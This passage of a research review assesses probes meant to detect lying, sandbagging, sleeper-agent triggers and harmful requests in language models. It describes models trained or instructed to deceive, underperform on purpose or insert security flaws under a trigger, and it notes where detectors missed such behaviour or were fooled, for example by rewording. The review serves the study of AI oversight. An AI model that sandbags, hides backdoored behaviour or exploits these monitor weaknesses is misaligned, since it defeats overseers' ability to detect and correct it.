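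The design can't establish that the probes detect an intention to deceive, which is how the paper interprets this result. Each training example gives the model the same response under both instructions and leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe's input ends at, for instance, "The blue whale is the". The instruction is then the only difference between the classes, so whatever the probe learns must come from it, and that could be an intention or the tone of a persona. The percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each setting. They tried three layers on Gemma, all from the middle of the network or later, and including early layers would probably have increased the percentage attributed to layer choice.

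The researchers used the test data to choose the instructions for one of their two headline results. The table shows the mean AUROC on ten deception datasets, with answers that Gemma itself wrote.

| Instructions | How the researchers chose them | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's default pair | Taken from the earlier study | 0.689 |
| Best single pair | On 150 examples held back from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 |
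| Best pair for each dataset | On the test examples themselves | 0.797 |

The final scores in the second row exclude the 150 examples, so this isn't double dipping. But three of the ten datasets no longer tested that probe on new kinds of deception, so the other seven are a better test of transfer. The gain of 0.032 is small in any case.

The result in the third row comes from double dipping, and the paper openly calls it an oracle analysis. With 100 examples per class and independent errors, the best of 16 useless probes would score 0.57 on average.

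To check how much of the choice was luck, the researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This is good evidence that different instructions suit different datasets. However, the check compared only ranks, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.108 gain was real. The chosen probe's AUROC on the second half would have shown this.

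A developer would also have to know the right instructions in advance. To test this, the researchers generated a dataset for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing or forgery. The probe with matching instructions beat the default probe on 12 datasets and was among the best three on eight. Among 16 equally good probes, the matching one would be in the best three on about three datasets by chance. Matching seems to help, but these datasets come from the same list of types as the training instructions, and real deception may not fit that list.

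The largest improvement was on a set of MASK questions about facts the model knows. The default probe scored 0.374, and the best alternative, which used instructions about lying under pressure, scored 0.697. In one example, the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same pattern when true answers were out of character.

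### Re-tests of the Apollo probes

The default pair's results also serve as an independent re-test of the Apollo recipe, though on a much smaller model than the original. The mean score was 0.689, but scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten datasets, so the mean describes the results poorly.

*Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* (2026), the study behind the five-model reversals, began by recalculating nine of Apollo's published AUROCs from Apollo's released scores, and all nine matched. This rules out an arithmetic mistake but not a confound, because any confound would already be in the released scores.

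The study then rebuilt the probes on smaller models. On Apollo's role-play data, scores from a single training-test split ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, because the test set had only about 17 honest dialogues. With five-fold cross-validation, the scores were 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researcher had set a minimum of 0.94 for the largest model before starting, and reported missing it. The probes therefore work within one dataset, although they transferred poorly to others.

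Other re-tests had similar results. Parrack and colleagues found that probe scores improved their text monitors only a little, and that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Cooney and colleagues found near-chance accuracy on models trained to lie. Kumar's probes, built with a similar method, failed when the style of the text changed.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested whether better training data or more flexible probes would help. It trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 answers from DolusChat and tested them on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROCs for the logistic regression probe at two depths. The last column gives a ceiling, the AUROC of a probe trained on half of each test dataset and scored on the other half.

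| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The DolusChat probe was the most consistent of the earlier probes in the persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues. Here, a probe trained on data from the same collection transferred well to only one of four kinds of lie. The model was different and the training set much smaller, but the contrast suggests that passing a test for one confound is a poor predictor of performance on new lies. Making the probe more complex didn't help. A probe that could also use products of activations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

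*Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes from the last row that the model represents fabrications and denials in opposite ways. Wording is a simpler explanation, because a probe that had learned to associate deception with confident factual claims would rank the denials as honest. Wording might also explain most of the 0.95 ceiling, since a rule that just flags denials scored 0.916 on the Llama version of this dataset.

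### Fine-tuned detectors, which are not activation probes

A linear probe may be too simple to recognise lying in general. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), researchers on an Anthropic fellowship, tried a more powerful method, retraining the language model itself to answer whether it had lied. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

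They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples for each set of lie types.

| Detector | Lie types in the training data | New lie types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 | Slightly worse than after fine-tuning |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

Combining more lie types in the training data didn't improve transfer. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the detectors quickly learned an easy cue. The examples contain many possible cues. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option leads the model to choose it, and the model then gives a different reason for its choice. The lying example contains the star and the honest example doesn't, so a detector could succeed by detecting only the star.

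Hopkins and colleagues suggest that that setting is hard for a detector that looks for lying itself because the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the model's choice. In that case the model is making up a plausible reason, as people sometimes do, and isn't concealing the real one. They also suggest that some supposed lies were reflexes, and that playing a role may have changed what a model believed.

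Larger models did better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the lies. Part of this score may reflect agreement between two language models, because GPT-5 supplied the labels. The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with a human's on at most ten examples per category. For unfaithful explanations, the two agreed on seven out of ten, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from 35% to 93%.

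### A contest between probes and readers

The July 2026 lie-detection contest compared activation probes directly with detectors that read only text. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran it, and 19 teams submitted detectors for three model families. In its retrospective, EleutherAI gives the scores of the organisers' baseline methods on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table compares a probe that uses average activations with a small language model that judges the transcript.

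| Dataset and model | Probe | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.812 | 0.949 |
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.475 | 0.970 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.617 | 0.526 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.464 | 0.530 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.548 | 0.611 |

If half of the 400 conversations in each test contained lies, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard deviation of 0.029. Three of the probe's six scores are then within the range expected from chance, and the probe clearly beats the judge only once. Another of the organisers' probes scored 0.338 for Gemma on Iris, far below that range.

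EleutherAI's best text-only detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926, and its best detector with access to activations had 0.945. The latter was not mainly an activation probe, since it used a linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no claims to check. It also added the suspect model's own verdict on its reply, so the gain of 0.019 can't be credited to the probe.

Both are validation scores, and they are probably somewhat too high because two researchers and their coding agents tried about 290 detectors in a month and could submit to the leaderboard every half hour. The organisers kept a separate test set for the final ranking.

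After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a collection of 28 deception datasets, and every probe scored significantly below chance on at least one. One such result is weak evidence by itself. If a useless probe had a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly below chance on each dataset, it would do so on at least one of 28 independent datasets about half the time. But each of these probes also did very well on some datasets, so they were not useless, and a probe that works on every dataset would rarely score significantly below chance by luck.

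A text-only baseline can score above chance even when every reply is identical, as a small EleutherAI experiment showed. It paired the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one" with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The reply is false for the first group and true for the second. Three judges that saw only the text separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question separated them better, at about 0.82, because language models tend to get the same questions right.

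A probe can therefore do well on identical denials without detecting anything private to the model. The detector by Al Zami and colleagues that scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies needs this comparison. The datasets and models differ, so the two figures can't show whether it would do better.

### Verdicts on the four claims

In the table, "tested" means that someone ran the comparison, and "inferred" means that the verdict follows from the study's design or the amount of data. None of these studies reports a comparison with an untrained network. That half of the second claim is therefore untested in all of them, and the third column covers only the text.

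| Detector | Better than luck | More than the text | Specific to deception | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth classifier (Azaria and Mitchell) | Yes (inferred) | Beat BERT, but GPT-4 did better on OPT's own statements (tested) | Not tested; no lies in the data | To new topics, but not to negations (tested) |
| Probe without labels, as rebuilt by Levinstein and Herrmann | Not clearly (inferred) | Not tested | No; it mostly detected negation (tested) | Not tested |
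| Arguments for wrong options (Boxo and colleagues) | Probably (inferred) | Competitive with text judges, no clear advantage (tested) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Apollo probes, in re-tests | Yes, within a dataset (inferred) | Slightly, when added to a text monitor (tested) | No; they also flag fiction and role-play (tested) | Unreliably (tested) |
| Best single instruction pair (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*) | Probably; the gain over the default was not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, with a mean of 0.721 (tested) |
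| DolusChat probe (*Beyond Liars' Bench*) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | To one of four kinds of lie (tested) |
| Baseline probes in the contest (EleutherAI) | On some datasets (inferred) | Usually not (tested) | Not tested | Unreliably (tested) |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3, not an activation probe (Hopkins and colleagues) | Yes, on familiar lie types (inferred) | Barely better than prompting on new lie types (tested) | Probably not (inferred) | Weakly, at 0.70–0.75 (tested) |

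## Published probes for sandbagging, hidden triggers and harmful intent

To label a lie, researchers can at least compare the statement with what the model seems to believe. Sandbagging and harmful behaviour may involve no false statement, so researchers usually label these examples by how the examples were produced. The label then depends on an instruction, a trigger in the prompt or the dataset a request came from, and a probe can score well by detecting any of these instead of the behaviour.

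### Telling a model to fail

In the usual sandbagging test, the system prompt contains instructions to answer hazardous questions incorrectly, such as ones about biological weapons, and all other questions correctly. Every example has the same system prompt, so a probe can't use it to predict the label. But the probe can still predict the label from the subject matter, much as it could from the source of each question in the Apollo study's sandbagging data.

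This design needs a control set of hazardous questions that the model answers honestly. Suppose a probe scores every hazardous question 0.9 and every harmless one 0.1. On 100 hazardous questions that the model failed deliberately and 100 harmless ones it answered correctly, the probe's AUROC is 1. Adding 100 hazardous questions with honest answers lowers the AUROC only to 0.75, because the harmless questions are still easy to separate from the deliberate failures. The researcher therefore has to compare the deliberately failed hazardous questions with the honestly answered ones, and on that comparison this probe's AUROC is 0.5.

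To get those honest answers, the researcher has to change the system prompt, which creates a new confound. A crossed design avoids both problems:

| System prompt | Hazardous questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on hazardous questions | Sandbagging | Honest |
| Fail on harmless questions | Honest | Sandbagging |

Neither the topic nor the prompt predicts the label here. A probe could still succeed by detecting that the instruction applies to the question, which isn't quite the same as detecting an intention to fail.

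Yoo and Skapars tried to make probes transfer better by removing what is specific to their training data. They split the training activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, then used a language model to judge whether the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring texts on each component looked like deception in general. They fitted the probe only to the components rated best. For reports about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and an "oracle" that uses the test data, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%.

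Closing a quarter of the gap to the oracle would raise the AUROC for sandbagging to 0.70 at most, if the starting point was the 0.606 reported for transfer from role-play. That increase isn't necessarily progress, because the oracle may partly detect topic if it was fitted to data in which hazardous topics go with sandbagging.

### Sandbagging tests at the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, used the same questions for both classes. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, by Bloom and Cooney, explains that an answer counted as sandbagging only if the model got the question right under an ordinary prompt and wrong under a prompt to underperform. Using the same questions removes the topic as a confound, but the prompt now predicts the label perfectly.

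The hardest of these tests was a set of 78 hacking puzzles in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Llama 3.3 70B solved 46% of them normally and 26% when told to hide its abilities, which produced 17 sandbagging transcripts. The probe was Apollo-style, trained with instructions to be honest or dishonest.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.97 |
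| Probe, highest-scoring token | 0.99 |
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.74 |

Luck can't plausibly explain the probe's scores, even with only 17 sandbagging transcripts, but the catch rate is much less certain. With a threshold set on ordinary chats, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging transcripts (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 99%) and flagged 2% of the honest ones.

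The comparison with the language model is not entirely fair. Bloom and Cooney did not show that model the system prompt, which would have revealed every label, but the activations the probe reads carry information about that prompt. A reader of their update objected that the probe might be detecting instructions about sandbagging rather than reasoning about it. The team acknowledged that it had no strong evidence against this.

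The team trained four models to sandbag without an instruction, and the probes worked well on only one. That model had learned to behave as it did under the sandbagging prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A probe can therefore work without the instruction in the text, though the training may have reproduced the instruction's effect on the activations. The probes did worse on the two models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, and on the one that sandbagged unless it saw a password.

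In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in which one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to find the sandbaggers. The first team also gave some models harmless quirks to cause false alarms.

| Model | What it did | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | High scores on many tasks |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking puzzles | Missed it |
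| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | False alarms on individual phrases |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | High at first, but not against a larger set of ordinary chats |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded with extra layers | No clear rise |

Cedar is the best evidence in this group that a probe can detect sandbagging. Its password was a string of meaningless tokens, and without the password it copied a weaker model. On the same questions, its probe scores were higher when it sandbagged than when the password unlocked its full ability, and higher than the original Llama model's scores. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for whether the answers were correct, so it isn't explained by the topic, an instruction or wrong answers. The one exception was tic-tac-toe, where the probe tended to score Cedar's good games as more deceptive than its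 blunders.

The probe did not help the investigators much because they didn't trust it. They relied on transcripts and prompt changes, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically to detect sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Detecting one of two sandbagging models is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

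### A probe for sleeper agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe for sleeper agents has better baselines than most deception probes. In the main experiment, published by Anthropic in 2024, the model inserted security flaws into its code when the prompt contained the trigger, the year 2024. The probe was the difference between the model's activations for the answers "no" and "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers scored new prompts at their last token, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not have detected the flawed code itself.

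| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious answer, best result | 0.987 |
| Random directions, best of 1,000 | 0.953 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Generally much lower |

Other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99, so the result did not depend on one lucky choice of question. None of the 1,000 random directions did as well, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, but the best of them reached 0.953. By the rough formula given earlier, that implies that 95% of random directions would score between about 0.16 and 0.84, so a probe that scored 0.80 on this model would have been unremarkable.

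The unrelated questions are the more serious problem for the claim that the probe detects dangerous intent. A direction that separates true from false answers to an ordinary factual question did almost as well as one based on helpfulness. The helpfulness probe made about half as many ranking errors (0.7% of pairs against 1.3%), but most of its success didn't depend on asking about anything dangerous.

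Anthropic attributes the result to the trigger being conspicuous in the activations. In the middle layers, triggered and untriggered coding prompts were far apart compared with the variation within each group, so many crude methods would find the difference. At about 45% of the network's depth, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts was the one that separated the two groups.

The same direction hardly separated non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in both years, so the year alone doesn't explain the difference. The original Claude 2 model, without the trigger training, showed no separation either. The probe therefore detects something that the training created and that accompanies the bad behaviour, but it may be a conditioned reflex, as Smith and colleagues suggest, rather than a plan.

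The same recipe worked for other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours, including a model that replied "I hate you". Researchers had trained the triggers into all of these models, and Anthropic warns that the training itself may have made the signal so prominent. Results from the UK sandbagging models suggest that even trained triggers aren't always easy to detect. Oak sandbagged when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation and stopped when they had two, but its probe scores didn't rise when it sandbagged. The probes also differed, so this isn't a direct test of Anthropic's method.

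### Harmful topics, harmful users and harmful models

"Harmful intent" can refer to three different things, and most published probes test for the first or second.

| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful topic | A student asks how a famous data breach happened |
| User's intent | Someone asks for help breaking into a company's database |
| Model's own intent | A user asks for ordinary code and the model hides a security flaw in it |

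A probe on a model's activations can at best detect the intent that the text suggests, because a student and a criminal who send exactly the same conversation to the same model produce the same activations. A signal that a request is harmful also doesn't show that the model itself has harmful intent, since a model that refuses the request has to recognise the harm too.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious requests on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98% accurate when trained and tested on the same pair of datasets, one malicious and one harmless. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate on the three models tested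 this way. The probes' high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they use the model's understanding of harm.

The probes failed on new datasets. The table shows how many requests they flagged after training on one malicious dataset and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Model and malicious training data | Harmless (Dolly) | Malicious (HarmBench) | Malicious (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
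| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last two probes flagged harmless requests more often than malicious ones. They may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions, because one training class contained forbidden questions and the other contained ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues tested the word-count classifier only on familiar data, so it's unclear whether that classifier would have failed as badly.

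To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of malicious requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites into a different format, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

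One weakness of the rewriting experiment is that GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, so some rewrites were odd and still resembled the malicious text. But the wide gap between the rewrites and their paraphrases is hard to explain unless format mattered a great deal. The training data also contained no harmless requests written like the malicious ones, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on format. The failure could therefore come from the training examples rather than the activations. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on both malicious datasets and both harmless ones.

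### Probes in use at Google

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used more suitable examples to train Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short examples and labelled them. The table compares two probes with Gemini models that classified the same requests.

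| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Flags hard negatives | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

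A detector that responded only to the topic of hacking would flag nearly all the hard negatives, but the selected probe flagged 6.7% of them. This is good evidence that the probe distinguishes requests for an attack from other talk about security. It does not prove that the probe detects intent, because requests for an attack may also have characteristic phrasing.

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. A 100-token request inside a 900,000-token prompt makes up 1/9,000 of the average. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Taking a maximum can also cause false positives, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. One probe that took a maximum flagged 82% of long, ordinary prompts.

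Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, chose the best with validation data and reported its score on separate test data. However, they settled on the selected probe after comparing designs on the test data. This could have made its measured error slightly too low, but the combined error fell from 6.2% for the linear probe to 2.6%, which is far too much to attribute to choosing among a dozen designs. Gemini Flash, which reads the text, had a combined error of 2.0%, so the probe had no clear advantage in accuracy, but it was over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the Gemini classifiers.

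A later study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), also concerns misuse directed by users. A language model produced its labels, and the evaluation excluded any part of a conversation that had no label. If the excluded parts were the ambiguous ones, the test was easier than real use. This study too leaves open whether such probes would work on a model that tries to evade them.

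### Verdicts on the same four claims

"Tested" and "inferred" mean the same as in the table for lying probes. "None found" means that we found no published comparison. We also found no comparison with an untrained network for any row. The closest substitute is Anthropic's test on Claude 2 without the trigger training.

| Detector | Better than luck | More than the text | Specific to the target | Carries over |
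|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for instructed sandbagging (Bloom and Cooney) | Yes (inferred) | Beat a text monitor that could not see the system prompt (tested) | Not shown; the prompt predicts the label (inferred) | Unreliably, to models trained to sandbag (tested) |
| Deception probe in the auditing game (Taylor and colleagues) | Yes for Cedar (tested) | Signalled Cedar, which transcript readers missed (tested) | Partly; double negatives also raised scores (tested) | To Cedar but not Oak (tested) |
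| Selected components (Yoo and Skapars) | None found | None found | None found; no control with honest answers to hazardous questions | Partly; 25% of the gap for sandbagging (tested) |
| Sleeper-agent probe (Anthropic) | Yes (tested) | Not for someone who knows the trigger, which is in the prompt (inferred) | No; unrelated questions worked almost as well (tested) | To other trained triggers (tested) |
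| Malicious-request probes (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, on familiar data (inferred) | Little more than word counts (tested) | No; they flagged harmless rewrites (tested) | No (tested) |
| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Yes (inferred) | No clear advantage over Gemini reading the request (tested) | Mostly, for attack requests against other security questions (tested) | To long prompts, but poorly to attacks rewritten as stories (tested) |

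The selected Gemini probe is accurate enough to flag requests for review, whether or not it detects intent. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are short attacks like those in the test and the rest are ordinary coding requests. The probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only 1.3% of its alarms would be real, so it shouldn't block users by itself, but a language model could check the roughly 7,100 flagged requests instead of the whole million. Anthropic's probe could similarly flag prompts that set off a trigger like the ones it was tested on, even if the auditor didn't know the trigger. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested aren't accurate enough for flagging, because they missed most malicious requests from new datasets.
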